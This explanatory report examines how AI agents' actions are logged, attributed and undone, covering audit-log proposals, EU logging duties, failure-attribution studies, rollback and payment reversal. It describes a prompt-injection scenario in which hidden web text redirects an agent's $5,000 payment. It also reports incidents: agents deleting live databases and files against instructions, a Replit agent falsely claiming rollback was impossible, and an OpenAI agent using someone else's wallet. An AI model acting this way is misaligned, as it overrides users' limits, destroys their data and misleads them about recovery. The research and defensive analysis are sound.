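Sharif's example log has six entries for an agent that makes a £500 payment: the start of the session, a sanctions check, its response, a decision to approve the payment, a call to the payment tool, and the end of the session. The recipient's name doesn't appear, because the format stores the details of a tool call only as a hash. The amount appears only as an estimated cost attached to the decision. The payment has no separate response entry, only the word "success" in the entry for the call.

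Someone trying to get that £500 back would need the details from another system. Sharif allows companies to keep one but doesn't require it. A public ledger entry would at least show the amount and the receiving address.

The proposals by Sharif and by Kuehlewind and Birkholz are both Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Neither version was an adopted standard. Sharif's expired on September 29, 2026, and Kuehlewind and Birkholz's on November 19, 2026.

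| Proposal | Aim | What it leaves open | Remedy for a victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nian and colleagues | Evidence for judging compliance and responsibility | Rules that depend on meaning or context | None |
| *Agent Flight Recorder* | Proof that nobody changed the entries | Actions that bypass the recorder | None, but it suggests deposits that operators could lose for fraud |
| Sharif | One format for all agents | The content behind the hashes | None |
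| Kuehlewind and Birkholz | Matching records from user, agent and service | Uncooperative services, collusion | None |
| Zhang | A record that users keep of their own agents | Refused actions, false reports | None |
| Surapani and colleagues | Actions that people can trace, limit and contest | What the person actually intended | A chance to contest the result |

Of these, the deposits come closest to providing compensation. An operator would put up collateral, and someone who proved fraud in the record could claim it. The deposits are meant to give outsiders a reason to check logs, so the payment would go to whoever found the fraud, who may not be the person the agent harmed.

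Surapani and colleagues want people to be able to contest what an agent did with their authority, but they don't say who would compensate them. They also describe a system that records which steps depended on which others, so engineers can rerun or repair only the affected steps. That could help with technical recovery, such as restoring a damaged database.

### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers must keep the logs for at least six months and make them available to authorities. The Act requires traceability but doesn't prescribe a design, so providers don't have to use a hash chain.

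This duty applies only to high-risk systems, and Surapani and colleagues explain that working in a sensitive field such as employment or education doesn't automatically make a system high-risk. The Act exempts systems that only do narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, as long as they don't materially influence decisions or profile people. An agent that pays a company's suppliers may not be covered.

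When Sharif and Zhang wrote, these duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system.

The logging duty is meant to help providers and authorities spot risks and monitor systems in use. It doesn't give anyone an agent has harmed a right to read the log or to receive compensation.

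In the United States, according to Surapani and colleagues, a concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre identifies weak audit trails as a gap and calls for logs that agents can't tamper with. The paper describes a problem to work on and is not binding. Singapore's governance framework for agents also requires traceability and auditability.

### Who holds the log, and who can read it

Unlike a public ledger, an agent's log usually belongs to the company that runs the agent, which is often the victim's opponent in a dispute. The company can withhold the log even if a hash chain prevents it from making undetected edits. To get the log, the victim may need a disclosure order, like those that courts make against cryptocurrency exchanges, and has to know which company to name in the order.

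Zhang's design gives the log to the user instead. This protects users from their own agents, but it doesn't help other people much, because the only evidence of harm to them may be a log that the user can rewrite. Zhang acknowledges that someone with full control of the computer can stop PunkGo, change its database and rebuild the hashes. The design's guarantees exclude such attacks.

Agents' logs can contain customers' personal data, business secrets and everything a user typed, which are good reasons not to make them public. The flight recorder encrypts each event with a separate key, so an operator can show an auditor three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest. The order, time and tool name of every event stay readable, so the auditor can see what else to ask for. But the operator still decides whether to provide the keys, unless a court orders it to. If the court orders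 it to hand over the key for a whole batch, every event in that batch is exposed.

Storing hashes instead of content protects privacy less than it seems to. Someone who suspects that an agent paid a particular supplier £500 can hash those details and check whether the result matches the hash in the log. A victim could confirm a payment the same way, if they knew exactly how the software had formatted the details.

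Linking records across companies creates another privacy problem. Kuehlewind and Birkholz warn that an identifier that lets auditors follow one task through several services also lets those services track the user. They suggest giving each service a different identifier, or encrypting the identifier so that only auditors can read it. Either would make casual tracking harder, but a victim would then need an auditor's help to trace the task across services.

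### How long to keep it

A log that holds mostly hashes takes up little space. Sharif estimates that an agent producing 10,000 entries a day needs 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes a year, so five years of entries would fit on an ordinary memory stick. Full prompts, documents and tool results would take up far more space.

Sharif recommends keeping logs for only 12 months for high-risk systems and six months for others. In the Bitfinex case, police took more than five years to find the thief's keys, so an operator following Sharif's minimum schedule could have deleted the log long before then. A sensible compromise might be to delete prompts and documents early but keep hashes and payment references for several years.

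European privacy law also lets people ask companies to erase their personal data. In Sharif's format, the operator replaces the erased entry with a marker that gives the time and reason for the deletion and keeps the original hash, so software can still check the rest of the chain. Everyone can see that an entry is missing, but an operator could delete an embarrassing one and cite privacy. Zhang and the flight recorder's designers prefer to encrypt the content and destroy the key when someone asks for erasure, which leaves the chain unbroken but the evidence just as unreadable.

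### The reply that logs were never meant to bring redress

Supporters of logging could fairly object that this expects too much of a log. Nian and colleagues, for instance, don't promise that an audit will lead to compensation. Aircraft flight recorders, similarly, help investigators find out why a plane crashed and prevent the next crash. Passengers' families get compensation through an international treaty that makes airlines pay up to a certain amount without proof of fault, and nobody considers flight recorders a failure for not providing it.

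This is a good defence of the research, and logs have other uses, such as catching faults early and clearing people who did nothing wrong. But after a plane crash, families know which airline to claim from before anyone opens the flight recorder. An agent's victim may have only the log to go on, so it matters whether its designers had victims in mind. Neither Sharif's format nor the flight recorder's has a dedicated field for the company that would pay for a mistake, or for the deadline for stopping a payment. Adding both fields would take perhaps a hundred bytes per entry.

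## Finding who or what is responsible in an agent's log

Even if a log names the company that runs an agent, a victim may have to show that the agent caused the loss and that the company is responsible for it. The word "attribution" can refer to identity (which agent acted), causation (what caused the harm) or responsibility (who has to answer for it), so it helps to separate them.

A log can identify the agent that took an action without establishing who or what was responsible for it. For example, it might prove that a particular agent sent money to the wrong account, but not whether that agent made the mistake or got a wrong account number from another agent. Even if the log shows where the number came from, people can still disagree about whether to blame the company that let its agents pay new accounts without verification.

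### Identifying the agent

*Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes several ways to identify agents. The table also includes signed delegation and ERC-8004, a specification for registering agents on Ethereum.

| Identifier | What it links | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised identifier (DID) | An identifier and the keys that can sign for it | Who holds the keys |
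| SPIFFE identity | A credential and a running program | Which person is behind the program |
| Agent Card, from Google's A2A protocol | An agent and the abilities its publisher claims for it | Whether the claims are true |
| ERC-8004 registration | A numbered token, the address that owns it and a file describing the agent | Who controls the address |
| Signed delegation | A user's key, an agent's key and limits on what the agent may do | Whether the user wanted a particular action |

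Signed delegation works roughly as follows. A user signs a statement that a certain agent may pay invoices of up to $10,000 until Friday. The agent attaches this statement to its payment request and signs the request with its own key. The payment service checks the limits and both signatures. An agent that passes the job to a sub-agent signs another statement, which should grant no more authority than the agent had. An auditor can then follow the signatures from the payment back to the user's key.

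But a valid key, like a blockchain address, doesn't identify a person. The name has to come from somebody who checked who holds the key, such as an employer that issued it to a member of staff. ERC-8004 has the same limitation. Besides the identity registry, it has registries for reputation and for checks on agents' work, so an agent can build up a long public history while its owner stays anonymous. An owner whose agent gets a bad reputation can also register a new agent.

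Surapani and colleagues distinguish authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which establishes whether the requester may do what it asks. An agent that has proved its identity can still exceed its authority, or cause harm while staying within it. Nian and colleagues point out that delegation systems deal with who is permitted to act, while finding out who caused an outcome remains largely unsolved.

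### Finding the step that went wrong

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could find the cause of a failure from a log. The researchers collected 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents worked together to answer a question. Three experts identified the "decisive error" in each run, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o and compared its answers with the experts'.

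The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of runs. A different method was best at finding the right step, but it succeeded in only 14.2%. Random guessing would have found the right step in about 19% of the shorter runs and 4% of the longer ones. In logs of more than 90 steps, every method's accuracy at finding the right step was close to zero.

The experts also found the task hard. They spent 84 hours on the 184 logs, or about 27 minutes per log, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. They settled these by discussion, so some of the answers counted as correct in this test were negotiated.

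Some of the difficulty came from the logs, which contained each agent's outputs but not its inputs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that in at least 21% of the 184 runs, a developer couldn't reliably identify the cause from such a log. They also recorded 220 new failures in full, and with these logs a model identified the right agent in 66% of runs and the right step in 30%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, accuracy fell to 54% for the agent and 17% for the step. Letting the model rerun the system from a suspicious step raised step accuracy to 33%.

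#### The best results of 2026

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) did much better on the original 184 runs, finding the right agent in 72.3% of them and the right step in 52.7%. Newer models explain only part of the improvement. When Deng and colleagues ran the three 2025 methods on the same new model, the best found the right step in 31.5% of runs.

DeFA works out which steps used information from which earlier steps, flags the suspicious ones, and traces the links from them forwards and backwards. In one run, agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. A web-browsing agent fetched one ranking correctly at step 12. At step 16 another agent mistook the eleventh film for the tenth, and at step 19 the system answered five instead of six. DeFA linked the three steps and correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error.

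Following information through a log is much like following coins through a ledger, and has a similar weakness. An investigator who knows only where information came from may not be able to tell an agent that accurately repeated a false claim from one that misread a true claim. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) found in *BLADE* that knowing only which steps depended on which gave mixed results. Accuracy improved more consistently when their software also checked whether each agent had used the information correctly.

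| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 184 real failures | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, 220 real failures, full logs | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Deng and colleagues, the same 184 real failures | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues, inserted errors | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Guo and colleagues, real failures of Magentic-One | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Guo and colleagues, inserted errors in Magentic-One | 84.0% | 80.9% |

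Scores are much higher when researchers have inserted the error themselves. Both tests with inserted errors use Who&When Pro, a collection whose creators took successful runs, inserted an error at one step, and kept the runs that then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). This gives a definite right answer, but it may also make the error easier to spot.

For Magentic-One, a team of five agents, Guo and colleagues used the same method to find the responsible step in 80.9% of runs with inserted errors but only 31.0% of runs that had failed naturally. Length probably explains some of the difference, because accuracy on the runs with inserted errors fell to 56.1% when the agents took more than seven steps.

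Inserted errors can also leave clues that have nothing to do with cause. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-counting classifier that processed each step separately, so it couldn't compare a claim with anything earlier in the run. It found 95% to 100% of the errors in the two systems in Who&When Pro that record agents' reasoning. Models trained on one system's answers scored almost perfectly, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning after the error.

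Models without that training lost at most 9 points, so they seem to rely much less on such clues. In another collection, a similar classifier found only 20% of natural errors, while GPT-4.1 found 54.5%. Models therefore seem to do some real checking. But the scores for natural failures are a better guide to how they would perform after an actual incident, and on those failures the best method picks the wrong step nearly half the time.

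#### Convincing explanations

A wrong answer can still come with a good explanation. In *Fine-MFA*, Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 270 real failures by agents that used computer screens or acted in simulated physical environments. In one failure, an agent filling in an expense claim misread an employee's grade as A instead of B at step 26. It therefore applied the full allowance instead of 80% at step 75 and entered too large an amount at step 83.

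The best setup, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 76 out of 100 for backing its diagnosis with evidence, but only 39 for locating the original error. When it explained how the error had spread, it scored 85 because the log supported most of the links it described. But it scored 15 for identifying the same events as the human annotators, and 3 for connecting them in the same way. An insurer or judge could easily trust such an explanation more than they should.

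#### When people disagree about the cause

The answer also depends on how a cause is defined. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through. Zhang and colleagues' definition makes the invention the decisive error, because it came first and correcting it would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the system could still have recovered until the checker failed to do its job. Chen and colleagues' definition of cause therefore already includes a judgement about responsibility.

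Even with an agreed definition, people don't always give the same answer. In Chen and colleagues' study, annotators' agreement before discussion was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people labelled each of 486 failed runs. A majority vote gave a usable answer for 98% of the runs in one set, which averaged 29 steps, compared with 92% of the coding runs, which averaged 120. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) merges several annotators' accounts of each failure.

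Sometimes no agent is at fault. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a broken software component or a badly written task, for example, can make a correct action look like a mistake. It recommends recording the cause as "unresolved" when the evidence can't show which plausible explanation is correct. That is sensible for engineers, but a victim who has to prove their case may then get no redress.

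### Audita and the protection against false blame

The methods above assume that the log is genuine, and most of them name a single culprit. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, propose a system that avoids both problems. It works as follows:

1. Each agent signs its messages, lists the earlier messages it is acting on, and states what effect it intends. The system seals the messages in a tamper-evident record.
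2. After something goes wrong, the system sets aside messages whose effects never reached the harm.
3. It works out which of the remaining messages, or missing messages, caused the harm, and grades each cause.
4. It reruns the events without each suspected cause to check that the harm becomes less likely.
5. It compares each agent's conduct with duties that somebody registered beforehand.

The grade for a cause is

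ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|),

where X is a smallest set of messages whose change would have prevented the harm, and W is the set of other messages that have to be held fixed for this to work.

Suppose two agents each order a machine to overheat a batch of chemicals, and either order is enough to ruin it. Cancelling only one order doesn't save the batch, so neither agent counts as responsible under a test that removes messages one at a time. Cancelling both does save it, so X contains two messages, W is empty, and each agent gets a grade of ½. If the machine had needed both orders, cancelling either would have saved the batch, and each agent would get 1. Because the grades don't always add up to 1, they shouldn't be used to divide the bill for the damage.

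Audita finds an agent culpable only if it both helped cause the harm and broke a registered duty. Du and Chen prove that an agent whose own signed messages complied with its duties can never be found culpable, even if other agents with valid keys conspire against it. The proof works because they define duties so that compliance depends only on what the agent itself signed and the inputs it acted on, not on accusations by others.

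Conspirators can turn an innocent agent into a real cause of harm, for example by arranging to do damage whenever it sends a routine message. In 600 simulated attacks of this general kind, the attackers always made the innocent agent a full cause of the harm, but Audita never found it culpable.

The guarantees hold only if investigators can rerun the system exactly, agents influence each other only through recorded messages, and nobody steals a key. If a thief did steal a key, Audita would attribute the thief's messages to the key's owner.

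Whether an agent is found culpable also depends heavily on its duties. When Du and Chen kept the facts the same and changed only the duties, the finding changed in 69.8% of cases. They also prove that, if agents can make honest mistakes, no such test can both clear every agent that followed its duties and catch every wrong output that caused harm. Some victims would therefore learn exactly what caused their loss, but also that no agent was culpable.

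#### How well it works

Du and Chen first tested Audita on a team of agents solving school maths problems. They measured how far each method's grades were from the correct ones, where 0 is perfect. Audita scored 0.159 without seeing the right answers to the maths problems. The best alternative, which uses a formula from game theory to divide credit among the agents, scored 0.223, and a language model asked to name the culprit scored 0.589.

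The comparison with the language model is rather unfair. Du and Chen calculated the correct grades using the same theory of responsibility that Audita uses, and by that theory 138 of the 145 failures had two responsible agents. A model that can name only one agent is bound to do badly, so the result is better evidence against asking for a single culprit than against the model's reasoning.

Two other experiments are more informative. In 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita blamed nobody, while the language models always named someone, even though the prompt allowed them to answer "NONE". Du and Chen also added forged entries to an unsigned copy of the record, which caused an innocent agent to be blamed in all 450 tests. When the record was signed, forged entries didn't change the verdict.

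Most of Audita's advantage depends on rerunning events. On Zhang and colleagues' 184 logs, which nobody can rerun, a simplified version named the right agent in 40.8% of runs, while ordinary language-model methods did so in 41% to 51%. Many companies use models hosted by someone else, which may not give the same output twice, so rerunning them provides only statistical evidence. An investigator also can't rerun a website that has changed since the incident. Du and Chen have tested Audita only on the maths team and in simulations, not on a company's working system.

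### An invoice paid to a stranger

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a $5,000 invoice from a supplier called Acme. The log contains these entries, all correctly signed:

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1 | User allows the main agent to pay invoices of up to $10,000 and asks it to pay Acme |
| 2 | Main agent asks a sub-agent to find Acme's bank details |
| 3 | Sub-agent reads a web page containing hidden text, which tells AI agents that Acme has a new account |
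| 4 | Sub-agent gives the main agent the new account number |
| 5 | Main agent tells the payment tool to send $5,000 to that account |
| 6 | Payment tool reports success |

The account belongs to a stranger. Planting instructions for an AI system in this way is known as prompt injection.

The log shows which agents acted, and the payment was within the user's limit. Surapani and colleagues suggest recording where information came from separately from who granted authority to whom. Here the authority looks valid, and the problem is visible only in the source of the account number. The page's author had no right to spend the user's money but got an agent with that right to spend it. If the log had contained only steps 1, 5 and 6, an investigator couldn't have told whether the agents had been tricked, had made up the number or had used an old record.

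With the full log, everyone can agree on what happened and still disagree about who should answer for it:

| Party | What they could argue | A possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| User | I asked the agent to pay Acme, and it paid someone else | You gave it permission to pay without asking you first |
| Deployer, the company that runs the agent | The user chose to delegate, and a criminal fooled the model | You let it pay an account it had just found on the web |
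| Model maker | We warned deployers about planted instructions | You advertised the model for handling payments |
| Payment tool provider | We carried out a valid request correctly | You could have checked whether the account was Acme's |
| Page author | Somebody else hacked my site and added the text | Your site's records show that you added it |

The log helps with some of this, for example by showing that the user never saw the account number. But the warnings, advertising, contracts and website records are all kept outside the log.

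Finding the cause doesn't settle who or what is responsible either. The payment would not have happened if the page had contained no hidden text, if the sub-agent had ignored that text, if the main agent had checked the number, or if the deployer had blocked payments to new accounts. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the sub-agent would probably be responsible because it made the earliest mistake, while under Chen and colleagues' definition, the main agent would be responsible if its job included checking.

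Under Audita, the result would depend on which duties the deployer had registered. If the main agent had a duty to pay only accounts on an approved list, it broke that duty and is culpable. If there was no such duty, the agents may have caused the loss without any of them being culpable. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction. If an agent tries to spend more than a properly recorded limit, the failure lies with the agent, but if a valid rule was missing from its setup, the failure may lie with the setup. In the invoice case, a missing rule would shift attention to the deployer, which had the most control over whether the rule existed.

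Finding that the main agent was at fault does not settle whether the deployer, the model maker or the user is accountable for what it did.

### Comparison with public ledgers

In most of the cryptocurrency thefts, the transfers were visible but the people behind the addresses were unknown. In the invoice case, the user can name the deployer, the model maker and the payment provider on the first day, but there is no agreement about cause and fault. The stranger who received the money may still be hard to find, and if the agent had paid in cryptocurrency, the user would have only an address for them. But the user may not need to find the stranger if one of the companies has to pay.

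The gap in fault is probably easier to close, because the parties can settle much of the question of liability in advance. A deployer and its customer could agree that the deployer will cover any payment to an account that isn't on the approved list. They would then need to know only where the money went and whether that account was on the list, and a decent log shows both. They wouldn't need to know whether the main agent or the sub-agent made the decisive error, which the best methods still often get wrong.

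A thief has no reason to make such an agreement and gains from staying anonymous. Registries can make honest operators easier to find, which would have helped Hugging Face when OpenAI's agent broke in. They do little to identify people who register under a false name or not at all. A criminal who runs an agent through a stolen account leaves the victim with both gaps.

Agreements also bind only the people who make them. If the planted text had led the agent to publish a third party's medical records, that person would have no contract with anyone in the table and would have to rely on whatever liability rules apply.

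## Undoing what an AI agent has done

People can often undo a mistake without settling who was at fault. An engineer can restore a deleted file whether the main agent or a sub-agent deleted it. But undoing a mistake depends on what was in place before the agent acted, such as a backup or a right to cancel.

### Three classes of action

| Class | Examples | What must exist beforehand | What remains after undoing |
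|---|---|---|---|
| Restorable | Editing a private file, changing a database record | A full copy of the earlier state and permission to write it back | Ideally nothing |
| Compensable | Ordering goods, booking a flight | A way to cancel or get a refund, with a known cost and deadline | Fees, delay, sometimes a worse price |
| Final | Disclosing a secret, sending cryptocurrency, cutting a piece of metal | Nothing makes undoing possible, so protection has to come before the action | The whole effect, unless someone chooses to help |

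Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, add a class for actions that change nothing and another for those that take a lot of human effort to reverse. They set three conditions for exact restoration:

1. Somebody saved the earlier state in full.
2. Whoever is undoing the action can write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

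An audit log can meet at most the first condition. Many logs would not meet even that one, because nobody can restore a file from a log that holds only the file's hash.

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use through MCP, a standard for connecting AI models to software. They judged that 333 of the tools change nothing, and they labelled 115 of the other 203 (57%) irreversible. These labels are rough. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, the new ratings matched in only 75 cases, and in 67 of the other 73 they classed the tool's actions as harder to undo.

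An action's reversibility class can also depend on details that aren't clear from the tool's name. In one test, Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab containing an unsent draft and then reopened it. Drafts in plain text boxes came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and drafts in an editor that supports formatting were lost in all three. *POLAR* (2026) treats reversibility as a matter of degree and gives each proposed action a score.

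### Snapshots and rollback

The simplest way to undo an agent's actions is to save the current state before it acts, check the result, and restore the saved state if something went wrong.

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built GoEX, an early system that can undo an AI agent's actions in two ways. In reversal, a language model writes an undo command for each action, and the software can test both in an isolated copy. In versioning, the software keeps the earlier version of a file, or holds a database change open until the user accepts it. Versioning is more reliable but slower, and other users of the database may have to wait.

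The GoEX paper accepts that the model might get the undo command wrong the first time it meets a new action. That risk is fine for a chat message but not for a company's only customer database. The paper does not report how often undoing worked. For actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email, GoEX restricts the agent's access instead, for example by letting it read emails but not send them.

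Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, measured how much undoing helps. STRATUS is a team of agents that repairs faulty cloud services:

1. It records the state of the service and scores how bad the fault is, based on alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines.
2. It tries a repair of at most 20 commands, adding each change to a stack.
3. It scores the service again.
4. If the score is worse, an undo agent reverses the changes, starting with the latest.

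For example, if a bad repair raises the score from 15 to 30, the undo agent brings it back to 15, and STRATUS can try something else. STRATUS refuses commands that it can't undo, or replaces them with ones it can. It moves a file to a backup drive, for instance, instead of deleting it.

| Version, using GPT-4o | Problems solved, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 |
| Several attempts, without undoing failed ones | 3 |
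| Several attempts, undoing failed ones | 9 |

Retrying barely helped unless STRATUS first cleaned up after the failed attempt. The difference was large, though the sample was only 13 problems. In a second set of 18 problems, STRATUS solved nine, but eight of the problems were unrealistic because the fault disappeared when the affected component restarted.

STRATUS's safety guarantee assumes that undoing an action restores the earlier state exactly and that only one agent changes the service at a time. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found any form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. Rollback of effects outside the system, such as payments, was even rarer.

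### When later actions depend on the mistake

Rollback gets harder once other people and agents have built on a mistake. Suppose the following happens in a company's supplier database:

| Step | What happens | Relies on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent A mistakenly replaces Acme's bank details | – |
| 2 | An employee adds a new phone number to the same record | – |
| 3 | Agent B pays Acme's $5,000 invoice to the wrong account | Step 1 |
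| 4 | Agent B emails Acme to confirm the payment | Step 3 |

Restoring the record to its state before step 1 would correct the bank details but also delete the phone number. It would not affect the payment or the email.

A better repair starts by blocking further payments to the wrong account. Somebody then corrects the email, tries to recall the payment, and changes back only the bank details. This requires knowing which steps relied on the mistake. Nian and colleagues point out that agents' logs usually show what each step did but not what it relied on, so an investigator has to infer the links. Delay adds to the work, because if the company pays Acme ten times a day and notices the mistake after a week, it has 70 payments to recall.

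Waghmare and Sufi tested ways to undo an agent's edit to a file that somebody else had edited afterward. Restoring the whole file erased the other person's work in all eight tests. A three-way merge compares the original file with the agent's version and the current one. It removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the file for a human when they were on the same line.

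They also tried undoing an agent's change in Git, which programmers use to track versions of their code. If a colleague had since made another change, the usual command for undoing the latest change removed the colleague's from the project's history and kept the agent's.

*DART* (2026) concludes that saved checkpoints aren't enough when later work must be kept, and adds a test of whether a rollback is safe. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that when several agents work at once, undoing one agent's actions may also require coordinating with the others.

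### Compensating actions

An agent can cancel an airline booking, though it can't restore the airline's database from a snapshot. The saga pattern, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed for databases in 1987, uses compensating actions like this cancellation for tasks with several steps. Each step has a compensating action defined in advance. If a step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

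Suppose an agent is arranging a trip:

1. It books a $400 flight, which it can cancel for a $50 fee.
2. It books a $300 hotel room, which it can cancel for free.
3. It tries to book a conference place, but the conference is full.
4. It cancels the hotel and gets $300 back.
5. It cancels the flight and gets $350 back.

The user is $50 worse off, so the saga hasn't restored the earlier state, but the loss is small and the user could have known about it in advance. If possible, the agent should book the conference first, because its failure is the most likely to make the other steps pointless.

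Compensating actions can fail too. The hotel's website might be down, or the deadline for free cancellation might have passed. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) adds that an action can take effect even when the agent gets an error message. If the connection drops just after the hotel accepts a booking, the agent may see an error, try again and book two rooms. The agent needs to check with the hotel before it retries or cancels.

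A person or a model also has to choose the compensating actions. SagaLLM uses a language model to choose them and to fill in details such as the booking number. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises this because the model can invent an action or a detail. A developer who lists the actions by hand avoids that risk but has to cover every tool.

### Holding actions back

When an action can't be undone, the best chance to prevent harm is before it takes effect. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds an agent's outside actions, such as messages and payments, until it has checked the whole task. Meanwhile, the agent edits a private copy of any files. If the task passes the check, the system makes the edits permanent and releases the held actions. Otherwise, it discards them all.

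Checking the whole task can reveal problems that checking each step separately would miss. Suppose an agent investigating a fault reads a log that contains a password, summarises the log, and posts the summary to a team chat. Each step looks normal, but together they could leak the password. Cordon tracks the link from the log to the summary to the message, so it can block the message.

Cordon's developers tested it on 45 tasks that each led to a forbidden effect. It stopped all 45, while checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14. Rolling back the private copy took a median of 4.17 milliseconds. The developers chose the tasks and adapted the checks themselves, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere. Cordon can't take back a message after releasing it.

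A simpler option is to delay each risky action for a fixed time, as some email services do by waiting several seconds before sending. As with delayed withdrawals from an exchange, the delay helps only if someone is watching, so ten minutes is little use when an agent works while its owner sleeps.

The agent can also ask for approval, but people who get too many requests may stop reading them. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see when their system would have requested approval. It would have paused all 29 attacks that they could link to a particular action, while a simple rule covering only actions that change something would have paused 18. The other 11 attacks all involved web visits, which the system treats as possible leaks once an agent has read data. In 1,209 harmless runs, the system would have requested approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run, and the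 simple rule would have done so almost as often.

### Spending limits

A spending limit caps the loss but doesn't undo anything. If an agent can spend up to $200 in any 24 hours and its owner notices a problem within three days, the loss is at most $600.

A limit on each payment is much weaker than a limit on total spending. An agent with a $50 limit per payment could spend $50,000 by making 1,000 payments. Five sub-agents with $200 limits could spend $1,000 between them unless they share one budget. Surapani and colleagues identify limiting the combined effect of many actions as one of the main unsolved problems in controlling agents.

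The wallet or payment service should enforce the limit, because a model may not follow an instruction in its prompt. The limit covers only that wallet, so it would not have prevented an incident in June 2026, when an OpenAI model that was testing a trading app failed to get free test tokens and so used someone else's funded wallet without permission. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, reports that the tokens came from a test network and had little real value.

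### Cards, bank transfers and stablecoins

How easily a user can reverse an agent's payment depends heavily on how the agent paid.

| | Card | Bank transfer | Stablecoin payment through x402 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can return the money | The cardholder's bank, under the card network's rules | The receiving bank, if the money is still there | The seller, by making a new payment |
| Usual time limit | Often about 120 days | No fixed period, but the chance falls quickly | No right to a reversal |
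| Public record of the payment | No | No | Yes |

For a card payment, the user can ask their bank for a chargeback, which takes the money back from the seller's bank. The seller can contest the chargeback with evidence, such as proof of delivery. The user's bank can also try to recall a bank transfer, but the receiving bank may need the recipient's consent to return the money.

x402 is a payment protocol that the exchange Coinbase launched in 2025. An agent asks a website for some data, and the site replies with a price and an address. The agent signs a stablecoin transfer, and the site delivers the data once it has checked or settled the payment. The basic protocol includes no chargeback or recall. An issuer might be able to freeze the tokens, but Circle generally waits for a legal order, and hardly anyone would go to court over a few cents.

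This is a reasonable trade-off for tiny purchases, since handling a dispute over two cents would cost far more than two cents. But an agent stuck in a loop could make 50,000 such purchases and spend $1,000, so it needs a limit on its total spending. For larger purchases, a smart contract could hold the payment until the goods arrive, though someone would still have to decide whether they had arrived.

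### What a signed mandate proves

A payment mandate is a signed statement of what a user has allowed an agent to buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, originally had three kinds. One records the user's instructions and limits, another the exact items and price, and the third shows the bank and card network that an agent was involved.

Suppose a user signs a mandate to buy running shoes for up to $120. If the shop charges $150, the mandate is strong evidence for the user. If the shop charges $115 and the user claims they never allowed the purchase, the mandate is strong evidence for the shop, unless somebody stole the user's key. If the shoes never arrive, the mandate hardly matters, because the dispute is about delivery. If the agent buys the wrong size, the result may depend on whether the mandate specified a size.

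The mandate therefore helps establish what the user agreed to. The card network's rules and the law still determine who bears the loss, how long the user has to complain and what evidence counts. A mandate could make some refunds harder to get, because it can weaken a cardholder's claim that "I didn't authorise this", which is often a strong one. If a malicious web page tricks the agent into buying worthless shoes for $115, the purchase is within the mandate, so the user needs another ground for a dispute.

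### Agents that deleted files and databases

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it not to make changes. It then reported that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway, and it worked. Replit responded by separating the databases its agents use for development from live ones. An agent's claim that a mistake is irreversible is not a good reason to give up on recovery.

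Other owners have been less lucky. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that Claude Opus 5 wiped a live database in July 2026 after mistaking it for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of months of editing work, after which the show couldn't air.

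In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* quotes Claude as admitting that it had deleted the files "through my own carelessness". There was no doubt about what had happened or which agent had done it, but Baude got his files back because Dropbox had kept earlier versions where Claude couldn't reach them (Cross, 2026, *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*).

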